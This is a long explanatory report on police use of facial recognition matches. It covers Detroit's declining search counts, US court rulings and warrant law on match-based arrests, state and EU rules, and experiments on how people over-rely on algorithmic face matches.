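Crime in Detroit has fallen in recent years, but far less steeply than the number of facial recognition searches. In an early year under the 2019 directive, the number of searches equalled only about 1 percent of the city's violent crimes, according to BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit’s controversial use of facial recognition*. The police could therefore have kept running as many searches even if violent crime had halved.

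Money is another possible explanation, because the department says it has spent nothing on facial recognition since 2022. But it can still use the Michigan State Police system to run searches, and its search rate was still high in the first half of 2023.

Searches by other agencies are harder to rule out. The department says its reports to the board include the searches that the state police run for it. To check this, BridgeDetroit asked the state police how many searches Detroit had requested since 2020. The state police told it to file a public records request, then quoted a price of $1,000. BridgeDetroit narrowed the request and was still waiting for an answer in April 2026. Even a complete answer would not include a match that a federal agent or a shop's security staff passed to a detective informally. There is no direct evidence that this happens in Detroit, though police in Austin and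 San Francisco have relied on other agencies' searches.

On balance, the changes that followed Woodruff's arrest probably caused most of the fall, through some mixture of stricter rules and greater caution, and the settlement probably pushed it further. Three sets of records would test this:

- **Refused requests.** The weekly reports count only the requests that analysts fulfilled. If detectives still ask for 100 searches a year and analysts turn most of them down, the screening rules explain the fall. If detectives have stopped asking, the cause is their own caution or the extra work that a match now brings.
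- **Searches by other Michigan police forces.** They can use the same state system but are not bound by Detroit's settlement. If their searches fell just as much, the cause is probably not specific to Detroit.
- **The state police's log of Detroit's requests.** This would show whether the department's own figures are complete.

### What the count leaves out

According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), the settlement aims to end warrants based on "unsubstantiated reliance" on a facial recognition lead. The number of searches is only indirect evidence of whether that has happened, because police could run nine searches a year and still break the agreement by arresting everyone the software suggested.

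The lack of any publicly known wrongful arrest from a search since the settlement is also weak evidence that police changed what they do. Before the settlement, about 800 searches led to three known wrongful arrests, or roughly one in 270. Police ran at most about 30 searches between the settlement and April 2026. If detectives had not changed their behaviour, the chance of another known wrongful arrest in that time would still have been only about 10 percent.

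Fewer searches protect people, because someone the software never selects can't be arrested over a false match. At nine searches a year and the old error rate, Detroit would expect one known wrongful arrest every 30 years, compared with about one every two years before. Ramis Wadood, a lawyer at the ACLU, welcomed the drop but told BridgeDetroit that the number "should be zero". The department still considers the software useful for identifying suspects.

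Neither side can show what the remaining searches achieve. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition leads to an arrest or conviction. Yet its directive requires an annual report to the board on how well the technology works and how many cases it helped with. The department could count the signed forms to find out how many arrests its commanders approved.

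### When the court's role ends

The court can enforce the settlement at either side's request until June 28, 2028. During that four-year period, the police may not propose weakening the protections they added after Williams sued. The training programme also lasts four years.

The directives stay in force after the settlement expires, until the department proposes a change and the Board of Police Commissioners approves it. From mid-2028, the department could ask the board to allow lineups straight after a match again, or to require one commander's signature instead of two. Police run so few searches that the board may have little experience of how the current rules work when it decides. The audit would help, since it should show how often police lacked independent evidence under the earlier, looser rules. Williams's lawyers have until June 2028 to ask the judge to confirm that the police carried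 out the audit as agreed.

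## What happens in law when police ignore the rule?

In the United States, an arrest that violates a police department's facial recognition policy is still lawful if the police had probable cause. The policy is an employer's instruction to its staff, and it usually gives no rights to the person arrested. A violation matters in court mainly when the police also broke a law, most often the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and seizures.

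The US Supreme Court has for decades treated whether police broke a rule and whether they violated the Constitution as separate questions. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), it refused to judge a traffic stop by the local police's own regulations, partly because such rules vary from place to place. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), officers had arrested a man for driving on a suspended licence when state law required them to issue a summons. The Court found no constitutional violation because the officers had probable cause. So even a state law does not change which arrests the Constitution allows.

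A breach can still help to prove what an officer knew or should have known. In *Hope v. Pelzer* (2002), the Court cited a prison system's own regulation as one reason why guards should have known that their treatment of a prisoner was illegal. Similarly, a detective whose lead report carried a printed warning will struggle to argue that he mistook the match for an identification.

### Suing the officer and the city

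Most lawsuits over these arrests rely on Section 1983, a federal law that lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. To win a false arrest claim, the plaintiff must show that police lacked probable cause. Innocence alone doesn't prove this, because police can have good reason to suspect an innocent person. If a judge signed a warrant, the plaintiff usually has to show that the officer misled the judge or the application was so weak that no reasonable officer would have relied on it.

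The officer can then claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time. To decide whether it was, courts look for earlier rulings on similar facts. The Supreme Court held in *Davis v. Scherer* (1984) that officials do not lose this protection merely by breaking a regulation, so breaching a facial recognition policy does not by itself remove it. Immunity is especially hard to overcome in cases about new technology, because the first people harmed by it have few earlier cases to cite.

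Cities have no qualified immunity, but a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, which can include a failure to train officers that amounts to deliberate indifference. A written "investigative lead only" rule may help the city, because its lawyers can say that the officer disobeyed it. If the officer also has immunity, the victim may be unable to collect damages from anyone. The victim's best argument is then inadequate training, because a city is in a weaker position if it gave detectives the rule but never taught them what it meant. Burt reports that the Reno police department's liability for a wrongful arrest depends on training.

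Claimants can also ask for a court order that changes police practice. Robert Dillon's lawsuit in Florida seeks a permanent injunction, according to the ACLU. But under *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a claimant seeking an injunction must show a real and immediate threat that the same thing will happen to them again. That is hard to show for someone the software has wrongly matched once, which is one reason reformers value negotiated settlements like Detroit's.

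### Osorio v. Kilmer

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky gave the clearest ruling so far that a match alone cannot justify an arrest. Alain Vizcay Osorio had spent time in jail on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed he was not at the bank when someone presented it. He sued Ryan Kilmer, a Florence police detective, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

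According to ID Tech, Osorio alleges that Kilmer relied solely on facial recognition and did not adequately verify the suspect's identity. His complaint cites the department's policy, under which a match is only a source of leads and cannot establish identity on its own. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case and denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also found "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

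The immunity ruling is probably the most important part for other claimants. If courts needed an earlier facial recognition case to hold an officer liable, the first victims could not recover damages. Meredith's ruling suggests that an officer should already know that an unsupported accusation, whether from a person or from software, is not probable cause.

The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Kilmer may later produce evidence that he corroborated the match, and he can raise immunity again. Officials can usually appeal a denial of immunity before trial, so a higher court may reverse the decision. Other judges do not have to follow the ruling, because a federal trial court's rulings bind only the parties.

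Its reasoning is also open to challenge. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can by itself establish probable cause for a search if the dog has performed well in controlled tests. It rejected a fixed checklist of supporting evidence and looked at all the circumstances instead. A police lawyer could argue that a well-tested algorithm deserves the same treatment. The best answer is that a dog can walk past a car without reacting, whereas an investigative face search returns somebody even when the offender is not in the gallery. The lawyer's argument would be harder to dismiss for a system that reliably returned nobody then.

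### When a witness has picked the suspect

Meredith's ruling concerns an uncorroborated match, so it helps people less if a witness also picked them from a lineup. The federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee generally treats an eyewitness's identification as enough for probable cause, unless the police have an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. A lineup identification after a match can therefore satisfy both the Constitution and the sole-basis rule.

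In August 2025, a judge ruled against Porcha Woodruff in her lawsuit against a Detroit detective, because Woodruff had not shown that her arrest lacked probable cause. A witness had picked her photograph from a lineup. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) quotes the judge's opinion that today's facial recognition searches "may be fundamentally unreliable".

A claimant in Woodruff's position has one promising argument, that the match itself gave police a reason to doubt the witness, since the software and the witness may both have responded to the same likeness. Courts do not seem to have widely accepted this argument, and until they do, an officer can say that no clearly established law required him to recognize that reason for doubt. Policies like Detroit's could help future claimants by making the danger common knowledge among police.

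Nijeer Parks's lawsuit in New Jersey, *Parks v. McCormac*, could have led to a ruling on a case without a lineup. Woodbridge police obtained a warrant after a search matched Parks to the photograph on a fake driving licence that a shoplifting suspect had given them. The case reportedly settled before trial, so it set no precedent. Settlements compensate plaintiffs sooner and spare them the risk of losing on immunity, but they delay the rulings that would make the law clearly established for later plaintiffs.

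### Warrants that leave out the match

A detective who asks for a warrant must swear to the facts, and a defendant can challenge the warrant if those facts were false or misleading. To get a hearing under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the defendant must make a substantial preliminary showing that the officer included a false statement deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the statement was necessary to establish probable cause. At the hearing, the defendant must prove the deliberate or reckless falsehood on the balance of probabilities. The judge then sets the false material aside and decides whether the rest would have justified a warrant. If not, the warrant is void and the prosecution loses the evidence police found by using it.

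Leaving out a fact can count as a false statement if the officer meant to mislead the judge or was reckless about doing so, and if including the fact would have defeated probable cause. An omission therefore doesn't count if the officer was only careless, or was dishonest but had enough other evidence. The same test is central to many lawsuits over arrests made with a warrant, including Osorio's.

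The central issue in *State v. Tolbert*, a Cleveland murder case, is this kind of omission. In February 2024 a street camera recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit shooting another man twice. Detectives saw the gunman run towards a building at 403 East 152nd Street. Six days after the shooting, while watching a live camera, they saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave the same area for a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Fusion Center, a regional intelligence office, which ran them through Clearview AI, a facial recognition system that compares faces with photographs from the internet. The result pointed to Qeyeon Tolbert.

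The report warned that a match was an investigative lead that "should not be solely relied upon for making an arrest", and that police could not use the results in "any court filing". The detective's sworn statement did not mention facial recognition or the warning. It said that police had used the Fusion Center and "received an identification" of the suspect, who was on parole at Apartment 1 in the building, but according to the ACLU's brief, the search had supplied photographs of several people.

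The warning may have made the omission more likely. A detective who is barred from citing a search in a court filing has an incentive to use the result without disclosing its source. The ban makes sense if it means that police must build their case without the match. But if they rely on the match at all, the judge needs to know about it.

Police searched the apartment and found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit. In January 2025 the trial judge excluded all the evidence from the search, comparing the Fusion Center to an anonymous informant whose information was "admittedly unreliable". Prosecutors told the court that the ruling had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge", according to The Record.

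An appeals court reversed the order that September, but it did not decide that the search was lawful. In *State v. Tolbert*, Judge Calabrese (2025) wrote that the trial judge had skipped both steps of the Franks test. The trial judge had not found that the detective made a false statement deliberately or recklessly, and had not considered whether the remaining facts would have justified the warrant. The appeals court sent the case back for those findings. By April 2026 the state was appealing again and the ACLU was defending the exclusion of the evidence, and that appeal appears to be undecided.

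The remaining facts make this a close case. Without the match, police could still tell the judge that a man who resembled the gunman had gone in and out of the building's front entrance. That is considerably more independent evidence than police had in most of the wrongful arrest cases. But only the sentence about the Fusion Center tied him to Apartment 1. A police report explained that the front entrance opens directly into that apartment, but it was dated the day after the warrant, so the judge did not have it when signing. The defence also argued that video from the night of the murder showed the suspect entering a different building.

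Defendants in Ohio have a second argument. In *State v. Castagnola* (2015), a suspect said he had looked up someone's address in court records. The detective assumed he had done this online, with his computer, and told the judge so as fact. Ohio's Supreme Court excluded what police found on the computer, because the judge must have a chance to assess any important inference. Calabrese describes an inference as important if it bears directly on probable cause and the reasoning behind it is complex. This test doesn't depend on the detective's honesty, so it could apply even when an officer sincerely believed that the software had identified the suspect. The step from "likely match" to "identification" seems likely to count as an important inference, since it depends on the image quality, the gallery and the examiner's judgement, none of which the judge could see.

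### What exclusion can and cannot do

Excluding evidence gives police a strong reason to follow the rule, because they can lose a murder case by breaking it. But exclusion mostly protects people who have something incriminating to exclude. Angela Lipps, for example, had nothing in her home that a court could have kept out of a trial. Exclusion also doesn't help people whom police release before trial.

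Excluding the evidence also does harm if the match was right. Tolbert has not been convicted, but if he is guilty, a killer would go free because of the detective's vague wording. Courts limit this harm by admitting evidence when officers reasonably relied on a warrant later found invalid, but an officer who misled the judge cannot use this exception. For a detective with enough other evidence, the safest course is to disclose the match and its warning, because an honest warrant application leaves the defence little to attack.

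A witness's choice from a lineup is harder to exclude. Under the Constitution, the defence must usually show that police used an unnecessarily suggestive procedure, such as presenting a single photograph, and that this created a substantial risk of error. A careful lineup that happens to include a lookalike may not count as suggestive, even though the lookalike makes the witness more likely to be wrong.

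### Whether the defence finds out

Defendants can raise these arguments only if they know that police ran a search. Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Constitution requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused. A convicted defendant who claims that prosecutors did not hand over such evidence must show a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result.

Two cases show how differently courts can apply that duty. In Florida, Willie Lynch asked for a new trial because prosecutors had not given him the other faces the search returned. In 2018 an appeals court refused, partly because he could not show that any of them looked like the man in the photographs, which would have been hard to do without seeing them.

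In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite result before trial. A state intelligence office had found no match for an armed robber, so detectives sent the footage to the NYPD, whose search produced Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Two witnesses then picked him from photo lineups. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose how the system worked, its error rates, any changes to the probe image, the other candidates and the examiner's qualifications. It reasoned that this material could help Arteaga challenge the witnesses and suggest that someone else was guilty.

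Arteaga reportedly later accepted a plea deal after nearly four years in jail, so no jury weighed the material. Disclosure has the same weakness in many other cases, because most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and the Supreme Court has held that before a plea, prosecutors need not hand over everything that could discredit a witness. A related disclosure case, *State v. Miles*, has reached New Jersey's Supreme Court, and a ruling for the defendant could extend Arteaga's victory to the whole state.

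The "investigative lead only" rule can make courts less likely to scrutinize the software. Expert evidence normally has to pass a reliability hearing before a jury hears it. In Tolbert's case, prosecutors said they would not present the facial recognition result at trial, so the court held no such hearing. A match can therefore lead police to a suspect without any judge examining whether the software works.

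Fan (2025), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, proposes notice and disclosure before trial whenever police identify a suspect by searching large databases, and experts to explain to juries how such searches go wrong. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* advises defence lawyers that undisclosed software gives them leverage if the case depends on the identification. Good records would make both strategies easier. The Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet's model policy directs police to keep records of every facial recognition examination, in line with the rules on evidence favourable to the defence.

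### Discipline

Discipline is the only consequence that follows directly from breaking an internal policy. It needs no proof of a constitutional violation, and qualified immunity does not apply. A chief can punish a detective for skipping a required check even if the suspect turns out to be guilty.

Some policies try to make internal discipline the only consequence of a violation outside criminal law. A model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), which represents local governments, states that a proven violation "can only form the basis for internal discipline and/or criminal charges". A police department cannot use its own manual to cancel a constitutional claim, as Osorio's case illustrates, but city lawyers can still cite this wording to argue that a violation proves nothing in a lawsuit.

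Discipline is weak because it depends on the employer. A supervisor may have approved the arrest, and punishing the detective could look like an admission of fault during a lawsuit. Departments also rarely learn of a breach unless the case against the suspect fails. Detroit can dismiss officers for violations, but its weekly reports cover only searches.

### State laws

A statute solves some of these problems because a police chief can't waive or quietly revise it. The statute's wording determines whether the suspect has any remedy.

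Maryland's law relies mainly on judges to enforce it. A judge who learns that police have only a match can refuse a warrant or end a case at a preliminary hearing. The law also keeps match results out of the trial. No published ruling appears to have settled whether a lineup counts as the independently obtained evidence the law requires.

Virginia's law goes further by barring police from including a match in a sworn application to establish probable cause for a warrant, though the defence may use one to show innocence. An operator who violates the department's policy or runs an unauthorised search commits a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $500 the first time and up to a year in jail after that. But the offence applies to the person who runs the software, so a detective who receives a properly obtained match and then arrests someone without investigating does not seem to commit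 it.

Virginia's ban also risks repeating the problem in Tolbert's case. If a detective uses a match to choose the suspect and then shows that person to a witness, the warrant application may contain only the witness's choice. The judge would then have no way of knowing that the detective had found the suspect through a search for lookalikes. Virginia could avoid this by requiring detectives to disclose the match but barring judges from counting it towards probable cause.

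Of the three laws, Indiana's deals most directly with lineups. It forbids police to hold one after a match unless they have other evidence. Defence lawyers are most likely to enforce the rule, by asking a judge to exclude the witness's identification. Courts do not always exclude evidence that police obtained by breaking a statute, so the rule's strength will depend on whether Indiana's judges are willing to exclude these identifications.

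New Jersey may join these states. ID Tech reports that a legislative committee has advanced a bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. For now, the state's main protection is the disclosure that *Arteaga* requires.

### The EU and Britain

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of facial recognition systems to provide for a check in which at least two competent people separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Governments can exempt the police from this by law if they consider it disproportionate. Article 26(10) covers retrospective searches by police. It forbids any decision that harms a person's legal position if police based it solely on the system's output. It also requires police to get approval from a judge or an independent authority within 48 hours for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person. The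 approval requirement exempts the first attempt to identify a suspect from facts linked to the crime, which describes most of the searches in the American cases.

Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. A similar sole-basis rule for live facial recognition, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025.

Once the later provisions apply, national authorities, usually the data protection regulators, will enforce them. Breaches can bring fines of up to 15 million euros, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the regulator. Neither article mentions lineups, so an arrest based on a match and a lineup would probably comply.

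Britain is still designing its law. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on November 4, the government promised a statute with specific powers and duties for the police. It also plans an independent oversight body with "powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards", which would take over the work of existing regulators. Currently, inspectors can report that investigators failed to corroborate matches but cannot punish them. The new body could fix this, but how much it achieves will depend on whether it can order a force to stop searching or only criticise it.

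British suspects already have some protection, though it was not designed for people selected by software based on their appearance. An arrest requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, and a person can sue if the police had none. A separate statutory code governs lineups, and judges can exclude evidence if admitting it would make the trial unfair.

| Rule | Who can enforce it | Penalty | Does it reach lineups? |
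|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland law | Judges, at the warrant or preliminary hearing | Loss of the warrant or the case | Unclear |
| Virginia law | Judges, and prosecutors against operators | Fine, or jail for repeat offences | No |
| Indiana law | Probably judges, at the defence's request | Possible exclusion of the witness's choice | Yes |
| New Jersey bill | Nobody until it passes | None yet | Its stated target is arrest warrants |
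| EU AI Act, Articles 14(5) and 26(10) | National regulators, from December 2027 | Fines, if the country applies them to police | No |
| British plan | A new oversight body | Not yet settled | A separate code covers them |

So far, enforcement has come almost entirely from people who sued or faced charges. Robert Williams won a settlement, Osorio can continue his lawsuit, and Tolbert persuaded a trial judge to exclude evidence. There appears to be no publicly known prosecution of an operator under Virginia's law, or ruling that throws out a Maryland arrest for lack of independent evidence. These laws may be deterring bad arrests, but the lack of cases could also mean that nobody is checking whether police follow them.

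## Why do people act on a match they were told not to rely on?

The lead report that named Robert Williams carried the words "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" in red, and a Detroit detective still based a warrant request on it. Some officers may ignore such warnings because they expect no punishment. But experiments suggest that people also rely on a match without meaning to, because knowing about it changes how they judge the faces. An officer who compares the two photographs may believe he has checked the match, even though it influenced his judgment.

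A match may also change where detectives look for other evidence, and it may lead each person in the chain to rely on others' checks. There is less evidence for these two explanations, and some of it comes from real cases.

### Choosing from a candidate list

People make many mistakes with candidate lists even when nobody hints at the answer. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed participants a passport photograph and eight similar faces that commercial software had picked from over a million passports. The eight appeared in random order, and in half of the trials one of them was an older photograph of the same person.

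Untrained participants and passport officers who check such lists at work were both right 48 percent of the time. Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent. Seven specialist examiners scored 69 percent, the figure Argueta and colleagues cite. They beat the other groups by about 1.1 standard deviations, which is a large gap by the conventions of psychology.

The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces, though they missed true matches about as often as everyone else. Wrong picks are the errors that lead to wrongful arrests, so it makes sense to send candidate lists to specialists, but a group of seven can't show whether training or natural ability made the difference. Years in the job did not predict accuracy, which ranged from 20 to 85 percent among individual passport staff. In an earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp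 and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent photographs.

### How a match changes the comparison

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how seeing someone else's answer first affects people's own judgments. They asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, and excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they were told came from a computer or from another person. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the other, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

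| Label | Same-person pairs judged "same" | Different-person pairs judged "same" | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish same-person pairs from different-person pairs and how much likeness they require before answering "same". H is the share of same-person pairs judged "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs judged "same". The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

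sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The labels clearly shifted the criterion, so volunteers who read "same person" accepted a weaker likeness. They could still tell faces apart about as well as before, and the differences in sensitivity were small enough to be chance. This counts against the idea that labels do harm by distracting people from the faces. However, the faces may have looked more alike to these volunteers, because a uniform rise in perceived likeness would produce the same numbers as a lower standard of proof.

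The effect was modest. Adding a "same person" label raised false matches from 19 to 25 per 100 pairs of different people and cut the likelihood ratio of a "same" judgement from about 3.7 to 2.9. Poor images probably make this worse. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people leaned further towards the algorithm's answer when masks hid part of the faces. Police often search with images that hide at least as much of the face.

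### Mock searches with scores and criminal records

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) reports a more recent experiment that comes closer to what police examiners do. The researchers recruited 149 American adults online and gave them surveillance images from real investigations, each with three candidates. They had found the candidates online and presumed them innocent, so picking any of them was a mistake.

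In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score most similar, at 4.2 out of 7 compared with 3.2 for the candidate with the lowest, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. But the scores had no effect on whom they accused, and each candidate received about a third of the wrong picks.

In the other task, the researchers replaced the scores with random biographical details. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one was in prison at the time of the crime, and one had served in the Coast Guard. The man with the convictions received 51 percent of the wrong picks, about twice as many as either of the others.

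The experiment can't show that a story sways people more than a number does, because the two tasks also differed in the race of the faces. The score task used only white faces and the biography task only Black faces, while most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, and they rely more on outside information when a comparison is hard. Participants also paid little attention. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had just seen.

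### Following the wrong answers and overruling the right ones

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, showed in five experiments that people helped by a computer were less accurate than the computer itself, which means they did not simply defer to it. British adults recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with help from a simulated system. The researchers chose which pairs the system would get wrong. They registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results.

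| System's accuracy | What differed | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Answer only | 75% | 83% |
| 97.6% | Answer and similarity score | 76% | 87% |
| 92.9% | Participants knew its accuracy | 77% | 84% |
| 92.9% | Participants did not know its accuracy | 74% | 81% |
| 54.8% | Participants knew its accuracy | 74% | 74% |
| 54.8% | Participants did not know its accuracy | 76% | 75% |
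| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find easy | 75% | 83% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs that people find hard | 77% | 83% |

The accurate systems improved people's scores by 0.7 to 1.5 standard deviations, but no group did as well as its system alone. Participants overruled many correct answers and accepted many wrong ones. The system's wrong answers lowered people's accuracy even when it erred only on pairs that about nine in ten people judge correctly by themselves, which are the errors a human check should catch most easily.

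Trusting the software more would have helped in these experiments, but that may not hold for police searches. The simulated systems could return a result of "different", whereas a police search without a minimum score always returns someone, even if nobody is a true match.

The poor system did no measurable harm, even to people who did not know how poor it was. Perhaps they noticed its mistakes over 84 trials. Detectives have less chance to notice such mistakes, because they may see only a few matches a year and each one shows somebody who looks like the offender.

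Trust also grows with use. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) studied 160 people in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* and found that those who trusted the system more gained more from its help. Nearly half of those who distrusted it at first later said it had helped them. A detective whose first few matches lead to convictions may therefore come to discount the warning on the next one.

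### Where detectives look next

An investigative lead is supposed to change where police look. It does harm if they look only for evidence against the person it names, but the experiments provide little evidence about this. Stewart and Kukucka describe a study in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before examiners saw them. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and called it a match more often, whether or not it was. In Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment, 22 of the 84 people who accused someone in the biography task chose the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime. They may not have read that detail carefully, but detectives in several of the known wrongful arrests passed over alibis that were almost as strong.

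Neither study followed an investigator over weeks of work. The best evidence of how investigators act over that long comes from cases such as Trevis Williams's, in which police counted his job against him without checking with his employer.

A detective who looks only for incriminating evidence can satisfy a sole-basis rule even when the suspect is innocent. Suppose he makes ten independent checks, such as whether the suspect owns similar clothes or has worked nearby, and each has a 10 percent chance of looking incriminating if the suspect is innocent. The chance that at least one does is 65 percent (1 − 0.9 to the power of 10). The detective can then report that fact alongside the match, and the arrest complies with the rule.

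Suppose that each check has a 40 percent chance of looking incriminating if the suspect is guilty. A guilty suspect would then have exactly one incriminating result out of ten about 4 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent for an innocent suspect. Together, the ten results are strong evidence of innocence, but the warrant application includes only the incriminating one.

Courts have sometimes encouraged the view that a lead needs little scrutiny. *Witness-Washing* (2025), a law review article, opens with a passage from *Geiger v. State* that describes a computerised face match as "simply a guide to put the investigator on the right track". According to the passage, the match's reliability doesn't matter because the match is not evidence in court. But if police use the match to choose whose clothes, workplace and photograph to examine, its errors affect all the evidence that does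 reach the court.

### Leaning on the previous reviewer

Another person's judgment seems to influence people as much as a computer's output. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, false matches were more common after a "same" label than after a "different" label, by 8.7 percentage points when the labels supposedly came from a computer and by 8.3 points when they supposedly came from a person. Yet 18 percent of volunteers said they distrusted other people to identify a face, while only 8 percent said they distrusted computers. People's stated trust in a source may therefore be a poor predictor of how much it influences them.

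Even skilled reviewers can be swayed by an expert's earlier decision. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants learned what a fictional "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had already decided. Their accuracy and confidence shifted towards that decision, and participants who were good with faces shifted as much as the rest. A second examiner who knows that a respected colleague has approved a match is in the same position.

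These experiments show that an earlier decision affects a later reviewer, but not whether an examiner becomes less careful because a detective will investigate, or whether a detective investigates less because two examiners have signed off on the match. Both seem likely. The phrase "investigative lead only" may even encourage the examiner to be less careful, since it implies that somebody else will catch a mistake.

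### Time pressure and caseloads

Wessler lists pressure to close cases among the reasons officers rely on matches. The closest experimental evidence concerns time pressure measured in seconds. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 American adults pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 92 percent of the time, and then answered again. They changed their answers on 17.7 percent of the two-second pairs and 14.8 percent of the ten-second pairs.

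The increase was small. An earlier version of the experiment found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant, perhaps because the faces were too easy. Time pressure did not clearly make people accept more of the system's mistakes, though the system made only six in all.

None of this measures the effect of a heavy caseload or a target for the share of crimes solved. Those pressures probably affect whether a detective phones an employer more than how he compares two faces, because a phone call takes time and may rule out his only suspect. They can't explain every case, since the officer who obtained the warrant for Robert Dillon did so after nobody had worked on the case for six months.

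### How far the laboratory resembles police work

The participants included passport staff and adults of various ages, not only students. White and colleagues' result gives some reason to generalise from ordinary people to officers without specialist training, but less reason to generalise to specialist examiners, who outscored both groups.

The experimental tasks differ more from real casework. Stewart and Kukucka used three candidates and White and colleagues used eight. New York's system returned 200 or more, according to an expert's affidavit published by NACDL (2019), an association of American defence lawyers. Real probe images are often worse than passport photographs, and the closest faces in a gallery of millions resemble the probe more closely than those Stewart and Kukucka found by hand. These differences suggest that the experiments understate the risk. Other differences could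 mean that they overstate it. An examiner can spend hours on a comparison and may consult colleagues. Examiners also know that a mistake could put somebody in jail, which gives them more reason to be careful than Carragher and Hancock's participants, who were paid £2.50.

The experiments therefore apply best to an officer who glances at two photographs and decides they show the same person, as the detectives in Kimberlee Williams's case did. They apply less well to a trained examiner, and hardly at all to the decision to seek a warrant, which none of them tested.

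### Warnings and training

Telling people to disregard a computer's answer seems to do little. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed participants pairs of faces with labels that were right for 60 percent of pairs, wrong for 20 percent and unresolved for the rest. Participants did worse on the wrongly labelled pairs, even when told to ignore the labels. In Carragher and Hancock's experiments, telling people the system's reliability made no detectable difference.

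Italian police are sometimes told to disregard the similarity percentages that their software displays. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) tested this advice with 180 people using a copy of the Italian system. Participants studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in lists of 50 faces. Some saw no percentages, some saw percentages, and some saw percentages with advice to disregard them. Overall, neither the percentages nor the advice had a significant effect on accuracy.

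Among people who viewed the faces one at a time when the right one was absent, wrong picks rose from 24 percent without percentages to 44 percent with them and 52 percent with the advice to disregard them. This is worrying, but each group had only 20 people, so the pattern may be due to chance. Those who received the advice also made more side-by-side comparisons, averaging about 47 compared with 27, but were no more accurate for it. A warning could therefore make an examiner work harder and feel more thorough without making fewer mistakes.

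Warning people that the culprit might be absent may work better than telling them not to rely on a match. In the lineup experiment that Kovera describes, mistaken picks fell by more than half when the instructions included this warning. It lets people know that they can answer "none of them", whereas "do not rely on this" leaves them to work out what to do instead. Stewart and Kukucka recommend the same warning for candidate lists, but they did not test it.

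Researchers disagree about how well training works. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits as small and inconsistent, while Naser and colleagues point to evidence that training with feedback helps. Both could be right, because police rarely get feedback. A detective may not learn for months that a match was false, and an examiner may never learn it. Training may also improve accuracy without reducing bias. Stewart and Kukucka cite a mock crime scene study in which misleading information influenced experienced investigators as much as students.

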